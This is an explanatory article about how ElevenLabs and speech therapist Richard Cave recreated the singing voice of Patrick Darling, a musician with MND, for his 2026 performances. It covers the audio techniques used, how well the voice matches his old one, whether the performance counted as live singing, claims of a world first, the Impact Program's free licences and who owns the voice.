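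After multiplying every cell by its mask, the program turns each column of the grid back into a short piece of sound. It overlaps these pieces and adds them up to produce a vocal stem, a recording of the voice on its own.

In a real recording, nobody knows |V| and |B|, so a neural network has to estimate the mask from the mixture. Engineers train the network on songs for which they have the separate studio tracks. They mix the tracks, give the network only the mixture, and compare its estimate of the vocal with the real one. They then adjust the network to reduce the error, and repeat this over a very large number of examples.

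Irish folk music recorded in a pub is difficult to separate into voices and instruments. If Darling sang the A at 220 hertz while a fiddle played the A an octave higher, the fiddle's frequencies, at 440, 880, 1,320 hertz and so on, would all coincide with frequencies in his voice. The network has to estimate how much of the sound at those frequencies belongs to each. Assigning too much to the voice leaves some fiddle in the stem, while assigning too little makes the voice sound thin or watery. Audiences also sing along, and a program that extracts all singing would keep their voices, so the ability to separate individual voices could have been important here.

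Separation also can't recover anything the phone didn't record. The kitchen recordings may have been more useful than their length suggests, because they had no band to remove.

### Conversion, where another person sings

Singing voice conversion is one of the two main ways to produce a new song in the same voice from clean vocal stems. A stand-in sings the song, and software changes the timbre to match the original voice.

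The best-known example is the American country singer Randy Travis, who had a stroke in 2013 that left him with very limited speech. For his 2024 single "Where That Came From", the singer James Dupré recorded the vocal, and Travis's longtime producer, Kyle Lehning, used AI to replace Dupré's timbre with Travis's. The team had 42 isolated vocals from Travis's earlier recordings to work with. Suitable recordings were much easier to get for Travis than for Darling, because a major label had recorded Travis in studios for decades.

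A typical conversion program breaks the stand-in's recording down into two streams. One describes the content, meaning which speech sounds occur and when, with as little information as possible about who is singing. The other is the pitch, measured many times a second. A decoder then combines both with the timbre of the target singer to produce audio:

output = D(content, pitch, timbre)

The training doesn't need recordings of Darling and a stand-in singing the same song. Engineers could take one of Darling's stems, extract the content and pitch, and train the decoder to rebuild the original from them. Later they would feed in the content and pitch of the stand-in's singing, and the decoder would still produce Darling's timbre. If the stand-in's range were an octave higher, they could halve all the pitch values first.

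The separation into streams is never perfect, so some of the stand-in's accent and tone tends to leak through. Retrieval-based voice conversion (RVC), a popular free program, reduces this by finding similar moments in the target's recordings and blending them in. But if the recordings contain nothing similar, as can happen with a very high note, RVC has no good match to blend in.

Pitch measurement is another weak point. Collins (2025), in *Composing for AI Voice Model Choir*, compared RVC with another free program, so-vits-svc, while making experimental music with models of celebrity voices. RVC followed the original pitch quite reliably. On its default setting, so-vits-svc made many pitch errors, which varied with the voice model, so the same melody came out differently in different voices. Choosing another pitch detector helped, and the rhythm stayed exact throughout. This isn't a benchmark,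 because Collins illustrates the comparison with a single 30-second excerpt, and he is a composer who liked the errors and used them to make odd harmonies. It does show that a converted voice can be out of tune even when the stand-in sang in tune.

Collins also used a badly played tenor horn, a noisy electronic track and ordinary speech as input instead of singing, and the programs gave them all a singer's timbre. The input therefore doesn't have to be singing, but the output follows it closely, so someone still has to give a convincing performance.

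Voice conversion would have improved on Darling's situation in 2024, when another singer had to perform his vocal lines in their own voice. The result would have had Darling's timbre but the other singer's phrasing, breathing and emphasis, and he would have needed that singer's help every time he changed a line.

### Generation, where a model sings

Alternatively, a model can generate the singing from lyrics and a written description, without anyone having to sing. The model produces the melody, the length of each syllable and the places where the singer seems to breathe.

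Commercial companies publish little about their systems, but open ones show how this can work. YuE, a research model released in 2025, works much like the speech models that predict codes for small pieces of sound. It was harder to build because songs have accompaniment, and loud instruments can obscure the words when a single code represents both. YuE therefore predicts one stream of codes for the voice and another for the accompaniment. It uses both streams at each step, which keeps the singer and the band together. As with speech, the user can get a particular person's voice by supplying a short clip, or engineers can train the model further on that person's recordings.

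The model assigns probabilities to the possible next codes and picks among them at random, so the same lyrics and description give a different performance each time. This is convenient for someone who can only type, because asking for another take requires no physical effort. It also makes precise changes difficult. A user who asks for one word to be held slightly longer, as a singer could easily do, may get a new version in which other things have changed too.

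### What Eleven Music does with a user's voice

Eleven Music, ElevenLabs' music generator, takes the second approach. *Eleven Music*, part of its documentation, describes it as a text-to-music model. Users describe the song they want and can supply their own lyrics. According to ElevenLabs' current guide, *Music*, they can build a song section by section, list styles to include or avoid in each section, and regenerate a section after changing it. All of this works with typed text, so it suits someone using an eye tracker. The guide doesn't describe a way to enter a melody note by note.

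To get a consistent sound, users can train a version of the model on their own music. According to ElevenLabs' *Music Finetunes*, a user uploads up to 50 tracks, each between ten seconds and ten minutes long and no more than 250 minutes in total. Training takes about five to ten minutes. The finetune determines the style, including the timbre and, if the tracks contain singing, the "vocal style". The written prompt determines the content, mood, tempo, language and structure. ElevenLabs' launch announcement, *Introducing Music Finetunes in ElevenCreative*, adds that users can upload stems and generate vocals without accompaniment.

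Ten minutes is very little time to train a large model on hours of audio, so the software probably changes only a small part of the model. A common technique, low-rank adaptation, keeps the model's original numbers fixed and adds a small correction to them. If one layer of the network is a table W of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, full training would adjust a million values. Low-rank adaptation replaces W with W + BA, where B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, and adjusts only the 16,000 values in B and A. ElevenLabs doesn't say that it uses this technique, but any method of this kind would rely mostly on what the model had learned about singing from other people, and use Darling's recordings to make it sound more like him.

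The goal of a finetune also differs slightly from that of a clone. ElevenLabs tells users to check that the output seems to come from the same artist without copying any particular track. This tests style, so a voice could pass without precisely matching the artist's.

ElevenLabs' copyright rules could have been a problem for Darling. Ordinary users are not allowed to upload copyrighted music, even if they performed it, and an automatic check rejects tracks that break this rule. Many Irish folk songs are old enough to be out of copyright, but modern songs aren't, and a phone video may belong to whoever filmed it. Removing the band from a recording doesn't change who owns the song. Large business customers can use material they own without this check. Cave's position at the company may have given him other options, though neither he nor ElevenLabs has described any.

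ElevenLabs has since released a feature closer to what Darling needed. It learns the tone and texture of a user's voice from a selection of their existing music, then applies it to new songs (Mulliner, *Introducing Vocals, a consistent voice for your ElevenMusic songs*). A related tool makes a song from a single voice recording. Both arrived too late for his February performance. The feature runs on Music v2, which ElevenLabs launched on 26 May 2026 (Wieduwilt, *ElevenLabs launches Music v2 with mid-track genre transitions and section-by-section composition*). Version 2.5 followed on 11 September (Mulliner, 2026, *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*).

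### What ElevenLabs hasn't disclosed

ElevenLabs has not published the method it used for Darling's singing voice. In its account of the event, the company says that Darling and Cave recreated the voice "using Eleven Music" and built the song around his "restored vocal model", but it doesn't explain what that model was, how much audio went into it, whether anyone sang a guide vocal, how many attempts they rejected, or whether anyone corrected the pitch afterwards.

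The simplest reading is that they trained Eleven Music on the vocal stems and had it generate the singing from Darling's lyrics. The Star's report also says he used the company's music generator to turn his old recordings into a singing voice. Particle.news' *AI-Recreated Voice Lets Patrick Darling Perform Live Again After MND* adds that he directs the nuances of the vocal by typing instructions. That would fit, but the article is an automated news summary, so it isn't strong evidence.

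Cave and Darling could also have combined both methods. The ten minutes of clear audio match ElevenLabs' requirement for a professional voice clone, whereas a finetune can start from a single ten-second track. Eleven Music can export a song as up to six stems, according to ElevenLabs' *Introducing The Eleven Album*, so they could have generated the song with an arbitrary singer, taken out the vocal, and converted it to a clone of Darling's voice. The melody and phrasing would then come from Eleven Music's general knowledge of singing, and only the timbre from Darling.

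The company seems more likely to have generated the singing with a model trained on Darling's voice than to have converted another recording, because generation fits its wording better. The choice of method affects how much of his singing style was preserved. A model trained on his stems could learn how he slid into a note or shortened the end of a line. Conversion would mostly discard those habits, since it takes pitch and timing from the other recording.

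### How much it sounds like him

The Star made the strongest claim about the result, calling the new singing voice "indistinguishable from the one he lost", but its article doesn't mention anyone who tried to tell the two apart. AudioShake writes that the new voice matched his natural one. Swallow, reporting for the BBC, more cautiously called it a "replica".

Both news reports quote Darling as saying that the voice "definitely sounds like me", and the wording around the quotation is so similar that they are probably based on the same press release. On stage, according to MIT Technology Review, he said that it definitely sounded like him but felt like "a different version of me". He also called the voice wonderful, but his praise was weaker than for his speaking clone, which he thought nobody could tell from the original. The difference makes sense because the singing recordings were much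 worse.

His opinion deserves a lot of weight. People are often surprised by recordings of themselves because they normally hear their own voice partly through the bones of the skull. Darling had performed for about a decade and had presumably heard many recordings of himself, so this difference should have misled him less than most people. But he had wanted this voice back very badly, and he was speaking at the company's own event.

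Cave told MIT Technology Review that Darling sounded a little raspy and slightly off on some notes in the old recordings, and that the clone had the same qualities. He thought this made the clone sound human.

Musicians measure small errors of pitch in cents. There are 100 cents between neighbouring notes and 1,200 in an octave, and the distance between two frequencies is

cents = 1,200 × log₂(f₁ / f₂)

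A singer who aims for the A at 440 hertz but produces 435 is about 20 cents flat (1,200 × log₂(435/440) ≈ −20), a fifth of the way to the next note down. Few listeners would notice this in a fast verse. The error is easier to hear on a long note next to an instrument playing 440 hertz, because the two sounds drift in and out of phase and the loudness pulses five times a second.

Many producers would correct a note like that automatically, so leaving it in was a musical choice. It is harder to tell whether the error was really Darling's. Generated singing contains small errors because the model learned from human singers, and Collins's experiments show that conversion can add more. To show that the clone had reproduced his habits, someone would have to measure the pitch of both the old recordings and the clone. If Darling tended to sing high notes 20 cents flat in the pub recordings, and the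 clone did the same on high notes but not on low ones, that would be fairly good evidence. Nobody has published such a comparison.

The cause of the rasp is also uncertain. It may have been part of Darling's healthy voice, and Cave seems to have heard it that way. But an overloaded phone microphone and imperfect separation also make voices sound rough. Early MND is another possibility, since the disease can make a voice hoarse. Darling had symptoms for about two years before his diagnosis, but they affected his voice last, so it was probably still healthy in most of the recordings. Their exact dates would help show whether MND contributed to the rasp.

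No one appears to have published a blind listening test of Darling's singing voice, in which listeners judge recordings without knowing which are real. Researchers could easily run one by leaving an old recording of Darling out of the training and having the clone sing the same song. They would need to add the same background noise to both versions or remove it from both, since the pub noise could otherwise reveal which was real. Each listener would hear pairs and say which was the original. Someone guessing would get about half right, and would score 15 or more out of 20 only about 2% of the time. People who knew his singing well, such as his family and the band, would be the most demanding listeners.

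## The song and the London performance of February 2026

Darling used his new voice to make a song called "Ghost of a Man I Never Met". According to MIT Technology Review, he wrote it for his great-grandfather, whom he never met. He and Cave spent about six weeks adjusting it, and probably spent much of that time listening to new versions from Eleven Music and rejecting them. Two of Darling's former bandmates, the guitarist Nick Cocking and the violinist Hari Ma, then added their own arrangements.

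### Who wrote and performed each part

Darling wrote the words, but it is less clear who composed the tune. ElevenLabs describes the song both as "composed by Patrick" and as one that he and Cave built with Eleven Music. The Star reports that Darling composed the music using the company's software, which fits either description.

"Composed" could mean that Darling described the song he wanted, listened to the tunes that the software generated, and chose one. It could also mean that he wrote the tune himself and used AI only to sing it. He had the skills to write it, since he was already composing on a laptop when he was interviewed in October 2024. The interview appears in the MND Association's *October 2025 Support grants* (2025). But Eleven Music's guide describes no way to enter a melody, so he would have needed another method, such as converting a stand-in's singing. The first reading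 is simpler and seems more likely. It would mean that Darling wrote the lyrics and had the final say on the tune, but didn't write the tune note by note as he had with his earlier music.

Other disabled musicians have kept more control over the melody. Fortune (2026) reported on a 49-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who hummed rough tunes into his phone and uploaded them to the song generators Suno and Udio, which turned them into demo arrangements for an instrumental piece. Darling can't hum a tune, so he needs a tool that works from typed text, which is a poor way to specify a melody.

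| Part of the song | Who or what supplied it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Darling | Nothing important |
| Melody | Darling, Eleven Music or both | Whether he wrote the tune or chose a generated one |
| Vocal | AI software imitating Darling's voice, with adjustments by Darling and Cave | The method, and whether anyone corrected the pitch or timing afterwards |
| Accompaniment on stage | Cocking on mandolin and Ma on violin | Whether the track also included generated instruments |

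It is also unclear how finely Darling could control the vocal. Particle.news reports that he directs its nuances by typing instructions, but this may be wrong. Its summary, which was written by a program and draws at least partly on a report in The Times, describes him typing through assistive technology while software turns the result into his voice. He also talks this way every day, so the summary may conflate his everyday speech with his control of the singing. Neither ElevenLabs nor The Star mentions such instructions.

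### On stage at the ElevenLabs Summit

The ElevenLabs Summit was a business conference. Its other sessions included a keynote by the company's co-founder Mati Staniszewski, a presentation on how brands and marketing teams use its products, and a talk about the security of AI agents. Darling's session was about the company's Impact Program, which gives free software to people with permanent voice loss and to nonprofit organisations. Gabi Leibowitz of ElevenLabs interviewed him on stage.

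Darling's answers must have come from a device, and because typing is slow, he had almost certainly prepared them in advance. That would explain why his remarks on stage so closely resemble those in the press. He told the audience that losing the ability to sing had "a profound and devastating effect" on him, and The Star prints the same sentence with "deeply" added. A prepared remark can be sincere, but these two quotations count as one piece of evidence.

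During the song, Darling sat in his wheelchair while Cocking played mandolin and Ma played violin. The finished vocal played through the sound system, and a large screen behind them showed the lyrics, including the line "So I sit and dwell on that tolling bell". His family was in the audience, and ElevenLabs writes that they heard him sing in public for the first time since his diagnosis. He had performed after the diagnosis, though his family may have missed those shows.

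"For the first time in years, I could hear myself sing again," Darling told the audience. Afterwards he told the BBC that he had felt part of the band again, and that people were seeing him as more than his illness. He had worried about this long before the summit, saying in the 2024 interview that he didn't want to be "Patrick, the guy with MND". The summit only partly solved that problem, because the company promised the story of his "journey with Motor Neurone Disease" in its listing for the session.

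Cave called the work a privilege and said he would never forget seeing the song performed with a live band. He also called the quality of ElevenLabs' voices "unmatched", but his position at the company makes that comparison less persuasive.

### Whether he sang live

ElevenLabs accurately advertised the session as "a live musical performance", since Cocking and Ma were playing live. AudioShake makes the stronger claim that Darling "sang" the song with his band playing live.

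The best argument that he did sing is that when someone types a sentence and a voice clone speaks it, everyone accepts that the person said it, even if they typed it days earlier. The woman who wrote in Maclean's had loaded her wedding vows into an app before the ceremony, and it would be absurd to tell her that she hadn't made them. Darling's words were his own too, and the audience heard them in a copy of his voice, in a version he had helped to shape, while he sat in front of them. It seems arbitrary to treat singing through a machine differently from speaking through one.

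But a vow depends on the person meaning the words at that moment, and it makes little difference what produces the sound. Live singing is different because producing the sound is most of the activity. The singer decides from moment to moment how long to hold a note or how hard to hit a word, and may get it wrong. Darling made no such decisions on 11 February, and nothing he did during the performance affected how the vocal sounded.

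Because the vocal was fixed, Cocking and Ma also had to follow it exactly. In a pub session, the players wait if the singer lingers on a word, but a recording can't adjust to the players in return. If a song lasts three minutes at 100 beats a minute and the players go just 1% too fast, they will be 1.8 seconds, or three beats, ahead of the vocal by the end.

Even if Particle.news is right about the typed instructions, they wouldn't change this. A person typing with their eyes could enter about three words during a ten-second line, and the software would then have to generate a new version of the line. Typing gives control over the song before the concert, as it would for a producer in a studio.

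Singing with an artificial voice can still be live. *The Sound Voice Project* (Kemp and Conway, 2024) describes work on the ElectroSpit, a talk box worn around the neck, to help people who have had their voice box removed sing at the right pitch. A talk box feeds the sound of an instrument into the performer's throat or mouth, and the performer shapes it into words with the tongue and lips. The instrument sets the pitch, but the performer controls the words as the audience hears them, so it is reasonable to call this live singing. It wouldn't have worked for Darling, because MND has weakened the muscles he would need. A brain implant could in principle avoid that problem, and Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* reports on one that responds almost instantly.

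Darling describes his experience more carefully than the companies do. He told the BBC that he "felt like" he was singing. In *Patrick Darling sings again at SXSW London*, Cave quotes him saying he was surprised by "how physically connected I felt" to the AI voice when he first performed with it, although he was "not actually singing". He found this hard to explain, but said it made him feel like a performer again.

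It seems right to say that Darling took part in a live performance of his song, with a recorded vocal in an artificial version of his voice. ElevenLabs explained openly that AI had produced the voice, so the performance wasn't like a pop singer secretly miming. Only the claim that he sang live is misleading, and Darling himself doesn't make it.

### Whether it was a world first

ElevenLabs opens its account of the day by announcing "a world-first in voice AI", but later describes the performance more cautiously as "believed to be a world-first live performance of its kind". It doesn't say who believes this or what "of its kind" means. The company also seems to have used an unqualified headline, since Plushcap's automated summary of an ElevenLabs blog post is titled *A world-first performance*.

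Darling was not the first person with MND to have a synthetic singing voice. Peter Scott-Morgan, a British scientist trained in robotics, learned that he had MND after his foot stopped responding in 2016. Before an operation that would end his natural speech, he recorded thousands of words for the speech researcher Matthew Aylett. Three months before the surgery, Aylett played him a demo in which a clone of his voice sang "Pure Imagination" from the 1971 film *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory*, according to The Next Web's *How Intel helped give the ‘world’s first’ cyborg a voice* (2020). The Scott-Morgan Foundation credits the clone to CereProc, which had earlier made Roger Ebert's synthetic voice, and describes its ability to sing as unique. But the demo was private, and the song was an old one.

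Recreated voices had also been used for new songs before. ABC News' *With help from AI, Randy Travis got his voice back* covered one in 2024, but it was a studio recording rather than a concert.

The closest precedent is the Sound Voice Project, which the composer Hannah Conway launched in March 2020 after her father lost his voice to a terminal illness. She and the writer Hazel Gould ran online workshops every couple of weeks for several months with 43 people who had experienced voice loss, along with relatives, health workers, researchers and musicians. Some participants had lost their voices to throat cancer, others to MND or Parkinson's disease. Conway turned the material into six short operatic pieces.

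One of these, "I Left My Voice Behind", resembled what ElevenLabs later did. Luke Halls Studio's *The Sound Voice Project* describes it as a piece for two choirs, one live and one digital. The live choir comes from Shout at Cancer, a charity for people who have had their voice box removed. The digital choir consists of synthetic voices made from recordings of the charity's members before their operations. CereProc was already testing ways to turn banked speech into singing, and Kemp and Conway write that it developed new programming so that the digital choir could sing words to a melody. Members could therefore perform alongside singing voices made from their own earlier speech.

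Kemp and Conway report that musicians performed all six pieces live, and that a concert version premiered at a Britten Pears Arts festival. Kings Place, a London concert hall, held a Sound Voice concert on 27 May 2022, almost four years before the ElevenLabs Summit. Its performers included Sara Bowden-Evans, a member of the Shout at Cancer choir, whose pieces included "I Left My Voice Behind". *Vocal Tract Organ for "Shout at Cancer's" Alaryngeal Choir* describes how the choir has performed with an instrument built around 3D-printed copies of its members' vocal tracts. The shapes came from medical scans, so the sound of each vowel depended partly on a particular singer's anatomy.

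The project's performers at Kings Place also included Paul Jameson, a man with MND. He learned that he had the disease in 2017 and lost his voice in 2020, according to the Royal Ballet and Opera's *Sound Voice Project exhibition*. "Paul", a piece that Kemp and Conway call a "dual aria", is about what his voice meant to him as he began to lose it. None of these accounts mentions a clone of his voice singing.

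This work differs from Darling's performance. Conway wanted the sound of a choir, so the software combined many people's voices, and the audience wasn't meant to recognise any one of them. She also wrote the music herself. Darling's song used a single voice that his family and bandmates could recognise, and he wrote its lyrics and at least helped to create its tune.

ElevenLabs' claim may therefore be true if "of its kind" means that someone who had permanently lost their voice premiered a song they had written, appearing with a live band and using a recognisable copy of their own singing voice. None of the earlier cases meets all these conditions. But almost any event is a first if the description is detailed enough, and a phrase as broad as "a world-first in voice AI" obscures how much of the idea already existed. Particle.news attributes a more modest claim to Cave, that Darling was the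 first patient to try this approach. If that refers to ElevenLabs' own method, Cave is in a good position to know.

### Where the press got the story

Most of the information about the performance comes from ElevenLabs, Cave and AudioShake, who all have an interest in its success. AudioShake's page about Darling, for example, is a customer case study that ends with an invitation to get in touch.

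The news reports didn't always disclose these connections. The Star's article, from the news agencies dpa and PA, places the performance "at an event on Wednesday" without mentioning that ElevenLabs hosted it. It quotes only Darling and Cave, and introduces Cave as a speech therapist who worked closely with Darling but leaves out Cave's role at the company. A reader would naturally take his praise for the voices as an independent clinician's opinion. ElevenLabs is more open about this on its own website.

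The BBC and MIT Technology Review did their own interviews, but both spoke to people who had worked on the project. The BBC interviewed Darling after the concert. MIT Technology Review interviewed Cave, whose comments on the clone's rasp and slightly off notes are more informative than the general praise in The Star.

This is a reason for caution about the untested claims of how closely the voice matches Darling's old one, but not a reason to doubt that the performance took place or that he enjoyed it.

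### Criticism of AI as a tool for disabled artists

Darling's performance doesn't seem to have attracted any published criticism from disabled people, musicians or music critics. Disabled writers have, however, criticised the more general argument that generative AI is good because it makes art accessible, which his story could easily support.

Art Crime Archive's *Accessibility or Exploitation?* makes the objection most forcefully, quoting the critic Daniella Ryan, a disabled writer and artist who regards generative AI as theft from other artists and thinks that anyone who truly wants to make art will find a way. The essay adds that people who defend AI as an accessibility tool rarely seem to care what disabled artists think, and use those artists to excuse unethical practices. Channel Kindness' *Art Has Always Been Accessible* also argues that nobody needs generative AI to make art. It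 says that disabled people are creative partly because they constantly have to work around barriers, and that they need better access, education and acceptance instead.

Darling's history supports part of this argument, because he had kept composing without generative AI. If Eleven Music supplied the tune of "Ghost of a Man I Never Met", he could already have written one without it, though perhaps more slowly and with more help. The argument is much weaker for the vocal. Another singer could have performed the song, but determination alone would not have let Darling hear it in his own voice.

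The objection about theft is harder to answer. Darling chose to use his own recordings, so imitating his voice took nothing from anyone else. But a music generator learns how singing and instruments sound from a large amount of other people's work, and his disability does not affect whether those musicians agreed to this or were paid.

In reply to critics, the musician with Parkinson's disease told Fortune that tremors, stiffness and fatigue had damaged his guitar playing while he was making an album. He felt he could either stop being creative or find another route. He also stressed that he used the AI demos only to show other musicians what he wanted, and that no AI audio went into the final mix. That defence wouldn't apply to Darling, whose song depended on an AI vocal in the finished performance.

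## March to December 2026: later performances, free licences and control of the voice

On 3 June 2026, less than four months after the London concert, Darling and The Ceili House Band played at SXSW London, a festival of music and technology. He premiered a second new song, "Polish Girl with the Irish Heart", in his AI singing voice. Cave writes that the audience danced, sang and applauded, and that Darling also gave a live interview using the AI clone of his speaking voice.

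### The SXSW London performance

Darling and the band played at 93 Feet East, a bar and music venue off Brick Lane, where Abbey Road Studios (2026) ran a two-day pop-up called "Abbey Road: Studio Four". Cave mistakenly says that Darling performed "on stage at Abbey Road Studios", which is several miles away in north-west London. SXSW London's publicity, *Patrick Darling & The Ceili House Band w/ ElevenLabs* (2026), contains the same mistake. It gives the venue as 93 Feet East but then says that the band will be "performing at Abbey Road Studios".

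The band had a 20-minute slot in the main bar, starting at 11:45 on a Wednesday morning. Abbey Road's announcement three weeks earlier listed more than 15 musical acts, but not Darling or his band. It listed ElevenLabs among the companies demonstrating new technology, so Darling probably got the slot through the company. Even so, this was closer to an ordinary gig than the February performance at a business conference.

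Before the set, Cave and the band led a 45-minute workshop in another room at the venue. SXSW London's *Where Inclusivity, Technology and Musical Creativity Intersect with ElevenLabs* (2026) lists this room as accessible only by stairs. Darling, who uses a wheelchair, may have joined the others only for the set in the main bar, or people may have carried him up. Either way, the choice of room excluded other wheelchair users from a session about inclusion.

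The workshop listing also argues that AI "did not displace a human artist" but helped Darling to continue as one. This is mostly fair. The software did take over from a person, since another singer had to perform Darling's vocal lines in 2024. But Darling had never wanted to give up singing them, and the project brought two of his bandmates back on stage with him.

AudioShake reports that Darling is planning an album and a tour, and Cave wrote after the festival that he would soon record more music at Abbey Road Studios. No album, tour or new recording seems to have appeared by early December 2026. That isn't very surprising, since Darling and Cave spent about six weeks adjusting the first song, and ten songs at that pace would take more than a year. Later songs should be quicker because the voice already exists, but touring with advanced MND would be hard however the vocals were made.

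### Other people who have used these tools

Abdi Omar, a rapper from Tottenham in north London, performed at the same festival. He has cerebral palsy, a condition that affects muscle control and usually results from brain damage before or around birth. Omar has never been able to talk, so he had no old recordings to clone. Instead, he designed a voice with a North London accent using ElevenLabs' software, and used it with Eleven Music to make the track "Limitless Minds".

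Unlike Darling's clone, which listeners can compare with the way he used to sing, Omar's voice has no original, so the only test of whether it is right is whether he thinks it suits him. In a video transcribed by GoTranscript as *How Abdi Omar Turns AAC Into a Limitless Voice*, he says that his earlier synthetic voice felt robotic and didn't convey his humour or emotions. He adds, "when your voice feels real, you feel more real". The video is partly an endorsement of ElevenLabs, but many other users of communication devices have made the same complaint about older voices.

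Rap also suits the technology in that a rapper's pitch can move much as it does in speech, so software can produce a convincing performance without holding a melody in tune. The rhythm is harder, because listeners can easily hear when a syllable is slightly late against a drumbeat.

In December 2026 a choir that includes people with MND released a charity cover of East 17's 1994 Christmas hit "Stay Another Day". One of the singers was Nonhlanhla Malinga, from Ilkley in Yorkshire, who has lost her speech to the disease. According to Good News For The UK's *Ilkley woman with MND features on charity recording using AI-restored voice* (2026), which summarises a Yorkshire Post report of 2 December, the project used old recordings to recreate the singing voices of Malinga and other choir members, partly so that their families could keep those voices.

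The computer-generated summary doesn't name the software. But a cover has to follow a familiar tune, so the team seems more likely to have converted other people's singing than to have generated the vocals from text.

Most people who use these tools want to talk rather than sing. In 2022, Mike Willis, a retired consultant who lives near Cambridge, played back a video message he had recorded for a colleague and noticed that his speech had changed. He banked his voice at once but, like Darling, was too late to get a good result. He later used ElevenLabs to make a much better clone from hours of filmed presentations. In the MND Association's *Meet Mike* (2026), he says that hearing the clone brought tears and then laughter, and that it had overcome the worst symptom of his disease.

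Willis obviously values the clone highly, but it hasn't yet made group conversation easy for him. His wife can only just understand his natural speech, and he finds communication difficult because he often changes topic mid-sentence. At the charity's local meetings he mostly sits and listens. He prefers online meetings because he can type in the chat.

### How the Impact Program works

ElevenLabs offers its software free to people with permanent voice loss through its Impact Program. The company says the programme began in 2024 as a small American project for people with ALS. The Irish Motor Neurone Disease Association says the first free licences for people with ALS or MND came that August. The programme now covers permanent loss or change of the voice from any cause, including stroke, cancer and cerebral palsy. Blind people, charities and teachers can also get some products free.

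According to Leibowitz's *Expanding access*, applicants create an ordinary ElevenLabs account, select "Apply for Impact Program" from the menu, and choose a partner organisation that covers their region and diagnosis. In the UK these include the MND Association, the Mouth Cancer Foundation and the MSA Trust, a charity for people with multiple system atrophy. Successful applicants get a renewable five-year licence for the Pro version of the software. Speech therapists can get a one-year licence, which lets them clone their own voices to show patients how the process works.

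Musicians need a different route, a partnership with University College London (UCL) that Leibowitz lists. It accepts people with any condition affecting the voice, also offers access to ElevenLabs' music software, and has Cave as its contact. Someone in Darling's position can therefore now apply for the same kind of help, but may still need Cave, or someone with similar skills, to find and clean up usable recordings. AudioShake says Cave is building singing voices in more than 70 languages. ElevenLabs advertises the same number for its creative software, so the figure probably describes what the technology can handle, not how many singers have used it.

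In March 2026 the company promised free access for one million people with permanent voice loss (ElevenLabs, 2026). Two days later, it showed its documentary series *11 Voices* at the original SXSW festival in Austin, Texas. In the series, eleven people with conditions such as ALS and cerebral palsy tell their own stories through AI voices. They include Omar and a man who survived a brain injury and makes music.

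ElevenLabs' *Expanding access*, an October 2025 version of the page that Leibowitz later updated, says the programme had set its target of providing one million voices a year earlier. The March announcement added a price and a promise of licences "for life".

By then the programme had supported about 7,000 people, or 0.7% of its target of one million. If it started in August 2024, it had added roughly 370 people a month. New programmes usually grow, but to reach a million within another ten years, ElevenLabs would have to add about 8,300 people a month, over 20 times as many. MND is too rare to supply those numbers, so most of the million would have to be people who lost their speech through more common causes, such as stroke.

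More recent figures don't show how much progress the company has made. The programme's web page, which ElevenLabs had updated by November 2026, mentions more than 2,500 partner organisations, compared with over 800 in March. But the newer total covers education and culture as well as healthcare. The directory includes a martial arts club in Mauritius that wants voiceovers for its events, and a group that runs an audio tour of a historic covered bridge. The page gives no newer count of people with voice loss.

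It is also unclear whether "supported" includes people who received a licence but never made a voice, or who made one and stopped using it after a week. One partner, the Scott-Morgan Foundation, asks applicants what having a free ElevenLabs voice would mean to them and lets them share their answers with the company. Applicants write these answers before they have used the voice, so the answers can't show whether it helped.

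### What the $1 billion figure measures

ElevenLabs values the pledge at $1 billion "in kind", meaning it will give services instead of money. That works out at $1,000 per person, or about $17 a month over a five-year licence. The company doesn't explain how it arrived at the total.

Companies often value such gifts at the retail price, which can be very different from what the gifts cost them. If a licence sells for $1,000 but uses only $100 of computing and staff time, giving away a million would cost the company $100 million, but it could describe the gift as worth $1 billion. It would lose sales only from people who would otherwise have paid, and many people with severe disabilities couldn't have afforded a licence.

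The figure also doesn't measure the benefit to recipients. The valuation counts every licence equally, although Willis might well think his voice is worth more than $1,000 and somebody who never opens the software gets nothing from it. The total is also a promise about the future, and the licences for the first 7,000 people come to $7 million at $1,000 each.

The offer is just as useful to someone who needs a voice, but $1 billion is a poor guide to how much ElevenLabs is spending and isn't directly comparable to a cash donation to MND research or speech therapy services.

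### Whether Darling owns his voice

The listing for the SXSW London workshop says that Darling "owns his voice and the music he creates". The March announcement promises that participants keep "full ownership of their voice models" and decide how to use them, but the company's standard terms of service give users fewer rights.

In its August 2025 terms for users in the UK and Europe, ElevenLabs (2025) agrees that users keep their rights in what they upload and in the audio they generate. For Darling, this would cover his old recordings and finished songs. But users also give the company a licence to copy, modify, publish and perform their uploads, including their voices, to provide and improve its services and develop new products. The licence is free, worldwide and permanent, and users can't withdraw it. ElevenLabs can also pass these rights on to other companies.

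The terms contain one important limit. ElevenLabs will not "commercialize your voice on a standalone basis" without permission. For example, it couldn't sell Darling's voice to an advertising agency as a product, but it could use his recordings to improve a general singing model that it sells to everyone, unless he had opted out. Users can opt out of training at any time in their account settings, but this doesn't undo earlier training.

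The voice clone has weaker protection than the recordings. The terms never state that the user owns the clone. They give ElevenLabs the same permanent licence to use it "to the extent" that the user has any intellectual property rights in it. Users can ask the company to delete a clone, which gives them real control, though less than most people would expect from full ownership.

The July 2024 terms for the same countries gave the company a licence of limited duration, which users could withdraw only where the terms or the law allowed (ElevenLabs, 2024). A year later the licence was "perpetual and irrevocable", with no exceptions listed. UK consumer and data protection law can still override a contract, so the company may not be able to enforce all of the later wording.

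Another clause could affect the planned album. Under the 2025 terms, free users may use the service only for non-commercial purposes, while paying subscribers may make money from what they generate. Someone with a free Pro licence seems to count as a free user, so under a literal reading they could not sell a song or charge for a concert. ElevenLabs is unlikely to want this, since it celebrates participants who have gone back to work using their AI voices in its publicity. More specific rules for the programme or for Eleven Music may take precedence, and Darling may have a separate agreement. But any musician who joins the programme should get written permission before releasing music.

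### What UK law adds

Contract terms apply only between the user and the company. Rights against everyone else come mainly from the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which treats the words, tune and recording of a song as separate works.

Darling wrote the words of "Ghost of a Man I Never Met", so he owns the copyright in them, which lasts until 70 years after his death. It is less certain who owns the copyright in the tune, because nobody has said how much of it Eleven Music composed. If Darling shaped the tune enough to count as its author, he owns that copyright too, for the same term. If the tune has no human author, it is a "computer-generated" work under the Act. The copyright then belongs to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the tune, and lasts 50 years from the end of the year the tune was made.

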